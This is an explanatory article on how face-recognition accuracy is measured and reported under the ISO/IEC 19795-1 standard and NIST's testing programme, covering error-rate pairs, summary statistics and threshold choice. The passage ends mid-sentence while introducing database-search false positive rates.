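# Headline accuracy figures in face recognition and AI safety evaluation: what biometric testing standards require

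## What a face-recognition accuracy figure counts

Face recognition is the automated recognition of people from images of their faces. It is one branch of biometrics, which also covers fingerprints, irises, voices and other physical or behavioural traits. Phones use it to check that the person holding them is the owner, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces use it to look for an unknown face in a collection of known ones. Sellers often sum up such a system with a single accuracy figure above 99 per cent. Even if the figure is correct, a buyer can't tell from it which mistakes the tester counted, what photographs the tester used, or how strict the system was during the test.

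The complaint that face-recognition accuracy figures mean little without details of the test is at least 25 years old. In 2000, US defence and justice agencies sponsored a comparative test of commercial systems, partly because they had seen vendors and would-be customers quote outstanding figures that were "virtually useless" without those details (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000*).

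Much of the remedy comes from a series of standards and a testing programme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standards, ISO/IEC 19795, which are voluntary and cover testing for all kinds of biometric systems. Part 1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), sets the metrics and general rules, and other parts give protocols for particular kinds of test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme, testing algorithms that developers submit. For years NIST called it the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), a name taken from the 2000 exercise. It has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which tests how well algorithms recognise the person in an image, and the Face Analysis Technology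 Evaluation (FATE), which tests how well they assess the image itself, such as its quality or whether someone has blended two faces into it. Neurotechnology, a company that submits algorithms, dates the start of FRTE to July 2023.

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model or its safeguards behave harmfully or could enable serious harm. They are a newer practice than biometric testing. To judge whether their results need the same treatment, we first need to understand how biometric test results are treated, starting with a single comparison of two faces.

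### From photograph to decision

Every comparison involves two images. The reference is the image the system already holds of a known person, such as the photograph in a passport chip. The probe is the new image from the camera. *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, describes the steps that follow. The software finds the face in each image and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of one person and different for photographs of two people. (In strict usage, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022) reserves "template" for the stored list, but engineers use it for both.) A comparator computes a single number from the two templates, called the comparison score. The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold, and a non-match otherwise.

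An algorithm's score can't be interpreted by itself, because each developer uses a private scale. Grother's talk includes the results of four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision returned 0.4118, and Grother lists both as strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but failed. Comparing the results requires knowing how often photographs of two different people would score as high. For the two recent algorithms, this would happen less than once in two million comparisons. The rate was 2 in 1,000 for NEC's algorithm and 48 in 100 for another 2014 algorithm, from Cogent, so Cogent's score was almost no evidence that the photographs showed the same person.

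In Grother's account, the system owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, so it is not a property of the algorithm. A bank worried about fraud can set it high and accept annoying some customers, while a phone maker may prefer to set it lower. The threshold the owner picks, together with the two error rates that follow from it, is the system's operating point.

### Two kinds of pair, two kinds of error

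To count errors, a tester has to know the truth about each pair of images from some source other than the algorithm. ISO/IEC has separate words for the truth and the verdict. A mated comparison involves two images of the same person, and a non-mated comparison involves two different people. "Match" and "non-match" are the system's decisions. Four outcomes are possible:

| | System declares a match | System declares a non-match |
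|---|---|---|
| **Mated pair** | Correct | False non-match |
| **Non-mated pair** | False match | Correct |

Each row has its own error rate at a threshold T:

FMR(T) = non-mated comparisons scoring T or higher ÷ all completed non-mated comparisons

FNMR(T) = mated comparisons scoring below T ÷ all completed mated comparisons

As the threshold T rises, the false match rate (FMR) falls or stays the same, while the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises or stays the same. A detection error trade-off (DET) plot shows one rate against the other as T varies.

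FMR is calculated over non-mated comparisons only, so adding a million easy mated pairs to the test does not change it. The word "completed" excludes every attempt in which the system never obtained a usable image.

Non-mated comparisons also involve no deception. Testers usually compare an ordinary photograph of one person with another person's reference. They used to call these "impostor" trials, but ISO/IEC points out that they do not accurately model a system facing real impostors. An FMR of one in a million is therefore the chance that one stranger passes for another by accident. It does not measure how often someone using a printed photograph or a mask would get through, and the 19795-1 standard excludes deliberate attacks from its scope.

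### The trouble with percent correct

Suppose a tester recruits 1,000 people and takes two photographs of each, one as the reference and one as the probe. Comparing every probe with every reference is a standard way to get the most comparisons from these photographs. Each probe is compared with one reference of the same person and 999 of other people, so the test contains 1,000 mated comparisons and 999,000 non-mated ones.

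Now enter a system that ignores the photographs and always answers "no match". It is right on all 999,000 non-mated pairs and wrong on all 1,000 mated pairs. That makes it 99.9% correct. It has also failed to recognise a single person. The pair of error rates exposes it at once: FMR 0%, FNMR 100%. (Quoting just one of the two would not be enough, since an FMR of zero looks superb until someone asks about the other.)

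The example is extreme but the fault is general. If p is the share of comparisons that are mated, then

percent correct = 100 × [1 − p × FNMR − (1 − p) × FMR]

and p is a fact about the tester's collection. It has nothing to do with the algorithm. Take a real result. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the company Iris ID's algorithm had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001 on one set of border photographs. On mated pairs alone, that algorithm is 98.92% correct. On an even mix of mated and non-mated pairs it is 99.46% correct. On the mix from the 1,000-person test it reaches 99.9988%. A marketing department could print any of the three without telling a lie, though nothing about the algorithm, the photographs or the threshold has changed.

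The mix of same-person and different-person comparisons in a test rarely resembles the mix in use. Most people who hold a phone up to their face own the phone, so most of those comparisons are same-person. When a test compares every image in a collection with every other, different-person comparisons outnumber same-person ones by a factor that grows with the size of the collection. In the 2000 test, vendors compared each of 13,872 images with all the others, more than 192 million comparisons in total.

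### From comparisons to transactions

An automatic gate may stay shut without comparing any faces, because the camera never got a usable picture of the traveller. Testers therefore keep a second set of rates for whole transactions, which can include several attempts. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of transactions with a true claim of identity that the system wrongly rejects. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions with a false claim that it wrongly accepts.

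What links the two sets is the failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR), the share of attempts that yield no image fit for comparison. For a transaction of one attempt, in a system where people claim to be someone already on file, ISO/IEC gives two formulas:

FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTAR)

A rightful user is rejected if the camera captures no usable image, or if it captures one and the comparison goes wrong. A wrongful user is accepted only if the image is usable and the comparison goes wrong in that person's favour. With an FTAR of 2% and an FNMR of 1%, FRR is 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or 2.98%. Out of 10,000 rightful travellers, 200 produce no usable image and 98 of the remaining 9,800 get a false non-match, so 298 are rejected. A brochure that quotes only the FNMR omits the 200 failed captures, about two thirds of the rejections.

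A developer can easily improve the accuracy figure in its brochure by tightening quality control, which throws out poor images before the comparison. According to the standard, this can reduce both false matches and false non-matches but lead to more failures to acquire. Suppose the developer of the gate tightens the quality check until the false non-match rate (FNMR) halves to 0.5% while the failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) climbs to 5%. The false rejection rate (FRR) then rises from 2.98% to almost 5.5%, even though the comparison looks better.

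Repeated tries by one person are not independent, because someone whose passport photograph is a poor likeness on the first try has the same photograph on the second. If they were independent and the gate allowed three tries, a rightful traveller would fail all three about once in 38,000 transactions. Because of this dependence, ISO/IEC wants testers to measure multi-attempt rates directly, from real multi-attempt transactions, and treats any calculation from single comparisons as a first approximation that can be quite inaccurate.

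The failure-to-enrol rate (FTER) is the share of people for whom the system cannot store a usable reference. (The standard counts enrolment transactions, each of which may include several tries.) The later counts exclude these people, which makes a system that is selective about enrolment look better. To compare systems with different enrolment failures, ISO/IEC offers a generalised false reject rate, which in the single-attempt case equals FTER + (1 − FTER) × FRR. If 1% of people cannot enrol, an FRR of 2.98% becomes a generalised rate of 3.95%.

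"Accept" and "reject" refer to the claim a person makes, so a false match does not always cause a false acceptance. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* describes a person who truthfully claims not to be in a database. If the system finds a false match, it rejects that claim, so the false match causes a false rejection. "Match" and "non-match" keep the same meaning whatever the person claims, which is one good reason to report FMR and FNMR even where FAR and FRR are the rates people experience.

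### Searching a database

Everything so far concerns one-to-one verification, in which the system compares a probe with the reference for one claimed identity. In one-to-many search, also called identification, nobody claims an identity. The system compares the probe with all or many of the references in a database and returns a list of candidates, which may be empty.

A search produces a list instead of a yes or no, so its errors need new definitions. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns anyone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is how often a search for someone who is in the database fails to return that person. Both depend on the threshold and the number of people enrolled. FNIR also depends on how far down the list the tester looks.

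Grother illustrates two ways of running a search with one list of eight candidates, whose scores fall from 3.142 to 0.016. In an investigation, the threshold is zero, so the system returns all eight and a human examiner reviews them. In what Grother calls "lights out" identification, the threshold might be 3.0, so the system returns only the top candidate and acts on the result without human review. If the right person were the second candidate, who scored 2.998, the examiner could still find them, but the automatic system would miss them.

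An investigative system that always returns eight faces does so even when the person being searched for is not in the database. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore 100%, and ISO/IEC says the metric is not meaningful for such systems. A human examiner has to reject the false matches, and the examiner's errors do not appear in the algorithm's figures.

Percent-correct figures are also a problem for searches. In a closed-set test, everyone the tester searches for is in the database, and testers often report the share of searches that put the right person first. That share can be very high, but it gives no information about false positives because the test cannot produce any. An innocent person's face comes up when the person searched for is missing from the database. ISO/IEC therefore requires identification tests to include people who are not enrolled.

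### Three kinds of test

The kind of test determines which of these rates a tester can measure. ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds, which a Policing Project brief on face-recognition testing compares to stages in building a race car. Engineers test the engine and tyres, then a trained driver takes the car round a track, and then the car races.

A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images, as FRTE does and as the large comparison in the 2000 test did. Because the images stay fixed, the tester can repeat the test and give every algorithm the same task, even at very large scale. NIST runs its evaluation continuously, and under the terms in its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a developer may submit a new algorithm to the main tracks every four months. The weakness of such a test is that it starts from photographs already taken. The collection contains no one who walked past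 the camera or looked at the floor, so the only acquisition failures left are images from which the software cannot extract a template. The resulting FNMR measures the performance of the algorithm, not of a complete system such as a gate.

A scenario evaluation tests the complete system, including the camera, with recruited people in a simulated setting. The US Department of Homeland Security held one in March 2018 at its Maryland Test Facility, which built a model security checkpoint. Biometric Update's *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* reports 364 volunteers and 4,368 individual assessments of systems, or twelve per volunteer. A scenario evaluation can measure FTAR, FRR and FAR because real people use real cameras and the tester knows who each person is. But it is expensive. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the facility, says it typically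 requires hundreds of volunteers. In 2000, Blackburn and colleagues ran only what they called a limited scenario evaluation, because a full one would have taken weeks and the vendors were paying their own way.

Only an operational evaluation directly measures a system in actual use, with the people who actually use it. It is also the kind of evaluation in which the tester knows least about who those people are. If a gate admits a traveller on someone else's passport, the log records a successful match, and unless another check catches the traveller, the false accept looks the same as a correct one. Conditions also change over time, so a second run may not reproduce the first. An operational test can give good figures for throughput and for how many people the system turns away, but reliable FAR and FRR require some independent knowledge of who the users were.

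Blackburn and colleagues treated technology, scenario and operational evaluations as successive steps, with the first used to narrow the choice of systems. They warned readers against opening the report at a chart to find out which system was best. Readers were supposed to look for the images most like their own problem, ignore irrelevant experiments, and then go on to the scenario and operational evaluations.

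### Nominal conditions

Most headline figures come from what testers may call nominal conditions, the standard, usually favourable conditions they designed the test around. For face recognition, these are typically well-lit frontal photographs of cooperating people. The ISO/IEC standard does not define "nominal conditions". The closest term in Grother's talk is "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and other factors within which the technology should work. One version allows the head to turn or nod by no more than 5 degrees and to tilt sideways by no more than 8.

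Testing under nominal conditions is reasonable, and many real uses, such as passport photographs, come close to those conditions. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) relied mainly on 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled live photos" of 12.3 million people, and also used three smaller sets of less constrained images. An accuracy figure can mislead when it is quoted without the test conditions. In a talk, Grother says a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within limits. Even with those conditions, he adds caveats for twins, covered faces, attacks, demographics and the details of the application.

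A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or a similar trait. Disaggregated reporting gives separate results for each group, condition and operating point, because a single average would hide such differences. NIST's charts also list a "nominal FMR", the overall false match rate at which NIST set the threshold. A nominal FMR of 0.00003 means that about 3 in 100,000 non-mated comparisons matched at that threshold in the dataset used to set it. The rate within any one group can be higher or lower at the same threshold.

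## What the ISO standard requires in a test report

ISO/IEC 19795-1 governs how people test biometric systems but sets no minimum performance. A test conforms if the tester plans, runs and reports it as clauses 7 to 12 require. A system that rejects half its rightful users can therefore have a conforming report, as long as the report gives that rate and describes the test behind it. The standard lists checking a system against a performance requirement as one use of a test, but that requirement has to come from somewhere else, such as a buyer or a regulator.

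In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so a tester can ignore a recommendation and still conform. Annexes marked "informative" give guidance and add no requirements. A test report therefore has to show how a system performs in poor light or for a particular group of people only if the standard makes this a requirement.

### The 2002 guide behind the standard

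Mansfield and Wayman (2002) set out most of these rules in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, almost two decades before the current edition. They wrote the guide for the UK's Biometrics Working Group because published test methods contradicted one another, and even single organisations had used a different method for each test. The first issue came out in 2000, and the revision drew on a trial of seven products in which the testers learned a good deal about that issue's shortcomings.

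Near its end, the guide lists what a report should give alongside the error rates, from details of the system to the data the tester left out. Almost every item reappears in the standard, often in the same words. Mansfield and Wayman expected that testers would often have to compromise and asked them to explain where they had, but ISO/IEC made most of the list mandatory.

The standard was first published in 2006, and the current second edition dates from 2021. In September 2024 ISO/IEC issued a corrected version to fix one formula, which had used the false positive identification rate instead of the false negative identification rate. On 20 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, a draft third edition reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies review it.

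### The rule against single-number summaries

Clause 12.2 deprecates single-number summary statistics, meaning that ISO/IEC advises against them but does not ban them. The clause lists three examples without defining them.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. An owner rarely wants to run a system at that threshold. At a border gate, an FMR of 1% would let through one in a hundred people who tried to use someone else's passport. Two algorithms with the same EER of 1% could have FNMRs of 3% and 40% when their thresholds are raised to bring the FMR down to one in a million.

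The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of the two error rates at a chosen threshold:

HTER = (FMR + FNMR) ÷ 2

A system with an FMR of 0.02% and an FNMR of 1.98% has an HTER of 1%. Swapping the two rates leaves the HTER at 1%, but the system then accepts about one stranger in 50 instead of one in 5,000.

The area under the curve (AUC) is measured on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, an older relative of the DET plot. The ROC curve shows the share of mated pairs the system accepts, 1 − FNMR, against the FMR as the threshold varies. A perfect algorithm has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen mated pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-mated pair. It covers every threshold, including many that no owner would use. Suppose one non-mated pair in 1,000 scores higher than every mated pair, and all the others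 score lower than every mated pair. The AUC is then 0.999, but the algorithm rejects every rightful user at any threshold that brings the FMR below 0.1%.

The clause introduces its examples with "such as", so it presumably covers percent correct as well. On an even mix of mated and non-mated pairs, HTER is 100% minus percent correct. Iris ID's algorithm was 99.46% correct on such a mix, so its HTER at the same threshold is 0.54%.

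ISO/IEC leaves room for an overall figure on two conditions. The method must be operationally relevant, taking account of matters such as the cost of each error and the level of security the owner wants, and the report must explain the method. The clause gives no formula, but an expected cost would be a natural candidate:

cost per attempt = p × FRR × cost of a false rejection + (1 − p) × FAR × cost of a false acceptance

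Here p is the share of attempts that rightful users make. Suppose a system has a lenient setting, with an FRR of 1% and an FAR of 0.1%, and a strict setting, with an FRR of 3% and an FAR of 0.001%. At a gym where members make 95% of attempts, a false rejection might cost £1 in staff time and a false acceptance £5 in lost fees. The lenient setting then costs about 1 penny per attempt and the strict one almost 3 pence. If the same system guards a hospital drug cabinet, with the same mix of attempts and the same cost per false rejection, but each false acceptance costs £10,000, the lenient setting costs about 51 pence per attempt and the strict one a little over 3 pence. A single figure of this kind can be useful because its assumptions are explicit, so a buyer with different costs can recalculate it. HTER amounts to the same calculation with equal costs and an even mix of attempts, which may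 not match the buyer's circumstances.

Averaging over several sets of test data creates a similar problem. *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, a 2010 conference paper by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, illustrates it with NIST's results for fingerprint software. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, one package accepted an average of 99.12% of mated pairs across four databases. Its results on the individual databases ranged from 98.45% to 99.55%, which means its FNMR ranged from 0.45% to 1.55%, more than a threefold difference. Wayman and colleagues called it "highly misleading and scientifically wrong" to present the average as the package's accuracy. They preferred to give the range across the tested databases, with an estimate of how much labeling errors in the databases might have lowered the results. Another package did worse on a database where the first did better, so a buyer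 could not even predict whether accuracy would rise or fall from one set of fingerprints to the next.

Following the ISO/IEC standard is voluntary. According to a footnote in the same paper, the NIST division that ran the fingerprint test did not at that time report its results in a compliant format.

### Error rates in pairs

The ISO/IEC standard requires testers to report FMR and the corresponding FNMR over the range of thresholds they used, rather than a summary figure. It recommends a DET plot if there are several operating points. An earlier clause says that testers "shall" quote FNMR with its FMR but only "should" quote FMR with its FNMR. The reporting table, however, requires both rates.

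"The range of thresholds tested" could be a single setting, with one pair of rates to report, because nothing in the clause obliges a tester to try others. This is likely with systems that return only a yes or no at their current security setting, with no comparison score. Drawing a DET plot for such a system in a live trial requires every volunteer to make the full number of attempts at each setting, perhaps "low", "medium" and "high". ISO/IEC forbids starting at the strictest setting and relaxing it until the volunteer gets in, which would mix up the effect of a lower threshold with the effect of another try. The tester also can't assume that someone who got in at a strict setting would get in at a lenient one. Mansfield and Wayman had already warned against that assumption, since each attempt in a live trial produces a new image.

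A report that gives comparison error rates must also give the failure-to-enrol and failure-to-acquire rates, or state that they are unknown. A technology evaluation on stored photographs will often have to state that the rate of failures at the camera is unknown. Such failures made up about two thirds of the rejections in the earlier border gate example. Reports on complete verification systems must give FAR and FRR, and reports on database searches must give FPIR, FNIR and the number of references enrolled.

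### The circumstances of the test

Error rates depend on the kind of test, the application and the people, so ISO/IEC requires the report to describe them. Its Table 1 makes these items mandatory:

| Item | What the report must give |
|---|---|
| System | Algorithms, sensors, user interface and supporting hardware |
| Test organisation | Who ran the test, where and when |
| Type of test | Technology, scenario or operational, with details of the image collection, the simulated setting or the real application |
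| Size | Numbers of people, visits and transactions per visit |
| Test crew | Demographics, method of recruitment, exclusions, likeness to the intended users, and training or familiarity with the system |
| Environment | Conditions during enrolment and later attempts, including lighting |
| Time gap | Interval between enrolment and later attempts |
| Thresholds | Quality and decision thresholds in the test, and the recommended ones for the intended use if they differ |
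| Control of factors | How the tester handled whatever might affect performance |
| Procedures | Rules such as when to declare an enrolment failure, and any abnormal cases left out of the analysis |

The thresholds entry lets a reader see when a tester used a setting that nobody would use in practice. The time gap matters because faces change. ISO/IEC requires an interval between the two images that suits the intended use. If the tester doesn't know the suitable interval, it recommends one as long as practicable. Mansfield and Wayman's 2002 guide gave a rule of thumb, to wait for the relevant body part to heal. It counted a haircut as an injury and so suggested one or two months for faces. That interval would be a poor guide for testing a border gate, where the passport photograph can be years old.

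Other clauses cover ways a tester could make a system look better than it is while reporting its error rates correctly. The test crew must not include anyone whose biometric data the developer used to build or tune the system. Testers may discard images only under criteria they set beforehand, and they must report the criteria and the number of images discarded. They may not discard an attempt because of its comparison score. Some vendors' software records only attempts that produce a match, so a tester who relied on those records would miss the false non-matches. ISO/IEC therefore requires the tester to record them by hand.

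Mansfield and Wayman did not accept synthetic images as best practice, but the 2021 edition of the ISO standard allows them if the tester justifies their use and reports the results for real and synthetic data separately.

### Four ways to handle lighting

A face-recognition test can't cover every factor that might affect its results, so ISO/IEC requires the tester to assign each influencing factor to one of four classes before collecting any data. This scheme is almost unchanged from the 2002 guide. The standard's own example is the skill and personality of the staff who run the test, but lighting is easier to follow. Suppose a system has an FNMR of 1% when light falls evenly on the face and 9% when a bright window is behind the person. The tester could do any of the following.

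- Vary the lighting on purpose. Every volunteer tries the system both ways, and the report gives 1% and 9%.
- Hold it fixed. All the trials take place in a windowless room, and the report gives 1%.
- Randomise it. A coin toss decides which lighting each volunteer gets, and the report gives about 5%, which is a fair figure for a site where half the attempts are backlit and wrong for most others.
- Ignore it, on the judgement that it makes little difference. The report then gives whatever rate results from the light that happened to be there.

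A reader is sure to see the 9% only if the tester deliberately varies the light. Testers still have decent reasons to hold a factor fixed or ignore it. Holding the light fixed makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the systems being compared, but it may also make the test less like real use. ISO/IEC acknowledges this conflict and leaves the tester to settle it. Testers have to ignore some factors because a test that controlled all of them would be unmanageable.

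To help testers choose, Annex C lists factors known to affect biometric systems. They include age, skin tone, beards, hats, heel height, smears on the lens and differences between supervisors. The environmental influences include the level and direction of lighting, and reflections. For each factor, the tester can ask what controls it needs, why it might be left uncontrolled, and what to record. The tester can attach the completed checklist to the report, but the annex is informative and does not require one.

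The annex also gives model entries. In one, the tester has observed that changes in daylight cause problems with enrolment and verification, so the trials are held in a room with no natural light and constant lighting levels. Under "record", the entry reads "not applicable". This is a legitimate way to hold a factor constant, but a reader would learn only that daylight causes problems, not how large they are. The entry about glasses is better. The tester found it almost impossible to enrol people wearing glasses on one face system and asked them to take their glasses off, but also counted them so that the failure-to-enrol rate could include them. A comparable entry for daylight would at least have noted how many people had failed before the tester blocked out the daylight.

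The 2002 guide has both entries in nearly the same words, but its warning about lighting was stronger. Mansfield and Wayman wrote that results from one "noise" environment, a term they applied to light as well as sound, would not carry over to another. The 2021 edition states that results from different environments "often differ".

A stricter ISO/IEC rule requires testers to collect comparison data under conditions that closely approximate those of the target application. A company would break this rule if it tested an outdoor gate in a windowless room and presented the results as a test of the outdoor gate. But the tester chooses the application and environment at the outset, and a company can choose an indoor application. For technology evaluations, the standard allows the tester to imagine a generic application, and the photographs may come from a collection whose lighting nobody controlled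 or recorded. The same clause requires a consistent environment throughout data collection, which, if anything, encourages a tester with no special interest in lighting to use a single lighting condition.

### What a conforming report can leave out

A report must give the test crew's demographics, but ISO/IEC says only that it "can be useful" to show error rates for classes of people such as men and women. A tester could therefore recruit equal numbers of men and women, publish one FNMR for everybody and still conform. If the crew doesn't resemble the intended users and the tester reweights the results to compensate, the standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the report also give the rates for each class. A separate part of the series, ISO/IEC 19795-10, deals with differences between demographic groups.

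The standard advises testers who study a factor such as sex or lighting to plot FNMR and FMR each against the threshold, with a separate line for each group or condition. Two ordinary DET plots are not enough if the system will use one threshold for everyone. The plots for men and women could coincide exactly even if women's scores were higher throughout, for both mated and non-mated pairs. At any shared threshold, women would then have more false matches and men more false non-matches, but the DET plots would not show this. ISO/IEC suggests drawing lines between the points on the two plots that have the same threshold, which makes the shift visible.

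Clause 9.11 requires testers to estimate the uncertainty in their results, but Table 1 marks reporting that estimate as optional. In 2002 Mansfield and Wayman asked for uncertainties only "if calculated", so the requirement to estimate them is an ISO/IEC addition. If a report gives no error margins, readers can't tell whether the tester left them out or never calculated them.

Part of this uncertainty is random and shrinks as the test grows, and the standard has rules of thumb for how large a test needs to be. The systematic part doesn't shrink with more participants. It can come from a test crew with too few older people, or from mistakes in the tester's records of who is who. Wayman and colleagues cite a NIST estimate that about 1 in 1,000 labels in government databases were wrong. If the records list two people as one, an algorithm that correctly tells them apart is wrongly counted as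 making a false non-match. Better algorithms are more likely to contradict a faulty record, so such mistakes lower their measured accuracy more. In one evaluation, NIST cut its graphs off at error rates of 0.001 because below that level it could not separate the software's errors from its own. ISO/IEC also suggests, but does not require, repeating part of a trial in different environmental conditions to check that small changes don't have a large effect on the error rates. That would be an inexpensive way to discover a problem with lighting.

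Together, these rules allow a report to cover only nominal conditions. Say a company tests a face-recognition lock for an office. It recruits 300 staff, mostly under 40, and has them use the lock in a corridor with constant artificial light, some weeks after they enrolled. The report gives FAR and FRR at one threshold, the failure-to-enrol and failure-to-acquire rates, and everything in Table 1. If the company has also followed the rules on planning and data collection, the report conforms, even though it contains no result for a sunlit entrance, no separate rate for the few older employees and no error margin. A careful reader could work out the first two omissions from the entries on environment and crew, but would need another test to find out how the lock performs in either case.

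## How the threshold and the size of the database change the error rates

Testing an office's face-recognition lock at one threshold gives one pair of error rates, and both change if the owner later moves the threshold. If the owner uses the same software to search a database instead of checking one claimed identity, the number of people enrolled also affects the error rates, because each extra face is another chance of a false match.

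### Building a DET plot

A DET plot starts from two lists of comparison scores. Suppose a tiny test produces ten of each kind:

- Mated pairs: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.45
- Non-mated pairs: 0.66, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08

At a threshold of 0.60, the system wrongly matches one non-mated pair (0.66) and wrongly rejects one mated pair (0.45), so both rates are 10%. The tester repeats the count at other thresholds:

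| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% |

Each row gives one point on the plot, with FMR on the horizontal axis and FNMR on the vertical. The full procedure in ISO/IEC 19795-1 uses every score in turn as the threshold, which produces a curve from the lenient settings at the bottom right to the strict ones at the top left. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the bottom left corner.

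A test with ten non-mated pairs cannot measure a nonzero FMR below 10%. The 1,000-person test described earlier has 999,000 non-mated comparisons, so at an FMR of one in a million it would produce about one false match, which is far too few to locate the curve accurately at that point.

ISO/IEC recommends against linear axes when error rates span several orders of magnitude, because the curves of good systems bunch up in the corner. On a 10 cm linear axis that runs from 0 to 10%, an FMR of one in 10,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from zero, and one in a million is a thousandth of a millimetre from zero. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold change the same length, which is 2 cm on a 10 cm axis that runs from one in a million to one in ten.

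The price is that equal distances on the page now stand for equal ratios. A fall in FNMR from 2% to 1% looks as big as a fall from 20% to 10%, although the second spares ten times as many people. A rate of zero can't appear at all. (The first DET plots, in 1997, used a different scale, the normal deviate, on which the curve is roughly straight if the scores follow bell curves. ISO/IEC allows either, as long as the report names the scale.)

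To use the plot, an owner picks the highest FMR they can tolerate, goes up from that point to the curve and reads off the FNMR. Grother calls FMR an instrument of security policy for this reason. Grother's example is Apple's Face ID, for which Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million, with a higher rate for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

In Grother's plot for searches of 12 million police mugshots, some non-mated scores are as high as mated ones. Grother attributes some of these to twins or siblings and others to mistakes in the records, where one person appears under two identities and a correct match counts as a false one. To eliminate the last of these false matches, an owner has to raise the threshold so far that many genuine pairs fail as well, which bends the left end of the curve sharply upwards. ISO/IEC tells testers to check outlying scores for labelling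 errors, and warns that removing any scores will attract criticism.

### Two curves that cross

If one system's curve lies below another's everywhere, the choice between them is easy. But curves can cross. Here are two invented systems, A and B, tested on the same photographs:

| FMR | FNMR of A | FNMR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 2.5% |
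| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25% | 4% |

The equal error rate (EER), the value at which a system's false match rate and false non-match rate are equal, is 1% for A and 2% for B. A buyer who ranked the systems by EER would choose A.

A would be the right choice for a gym that can accept an FMR of one in 100, because out of 1,000 genuine attempts it wrongly rejects 10, while B rejects 21. For a bank that wants an FMR of one in a million, choosing A would be a bad mistake, because it rejects 250 and B rejects 40. The curves cross somewhere between an FMR of one in 100 and one in 1,000, and the EER describes only one point, where the FMR is higher than at the crossing.

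Systems like these could make different kinds of error. B might fail to match about 2% of genuine photographs at almost any setting, but reliably give strangers low scores. A might match nearly every genuine photograph but occasionally give two strangers a high score. B would then look worse than A at a lenient threshold and better at a strict one.

### Comparing algorithms at a fixed false match rate

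Because developers' score scales differ, NIST compares algorithms at a fixed FMR instead of a fixed threshold. For each algorithm, it finds the threshold at which the non-mated comparisons produce the chosen FMR, then counts how many mated comparisons score below that threshold. On a DET plot, this means comparing the heights of the curves along a vertical line at that FMR. The default FMR in NIST's one-to-one test is one in a million, according to Biometric Update.

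The Iris ID algorithm mentioned earlier, with its FNMR of 1.08% on border photographs, ranked 112th among more than 350 at that setting in March 2026. Biometric Update listed submissions from QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders had changed by September. Grother has charted the FNMR of one American developer, ROC, at the same FMR from 2017 to 2026 and describes the gains as broad and durable. Most remaining errors come from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

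Even at a fixed FMR, an algorithm's rank depends on the kind of photographs being compared. ROC's newest algorithm in March had the fourth-lowest FNMR on pairs of mugshots, but came 14th when one photograph showed a head turned by 45 degrees or more. In a November report card for another developer, KYB-AI, NIST (2026) likewise notes that the most accurate algorithms vary by dataset. The card plots KYB-AI's DET curves beside those of several leaders, and readers can point at a curve to see the threshold for each pair of error rates.

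On the same card, NIST fixes the FMR separately for each dataset, so one algorithm may have a threshold of, say, 0.41 for mugshots and 0.45 for border photographs. This makes the comparison between algorithms fair, but the owner of a real system usually sets one threshold before knowing what the photographs will be like. An owner who used the mugshot threshold at a border would get a higher FMR than the table lists, and a lower FNMR.

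System owners often use the threshold the developer recommends. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), developers often calibrate that threshold in internal trials, whose participants may differ from the people the system will be used on. Because the false match rate (FMR) varies between groups, the threshold may produce a different FMR in use than it did in the trials.

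### From one comparison to a whole database

An FMR of one in a million is safe for unlocking a phone, but a database search compares the probe with every enrolled face, and a single false match is enough to produce a false positive.

Suppose the person in the probe is not enrolled. The chance that one comparison correctly gives a non-match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N of them do so is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that at least one fails:

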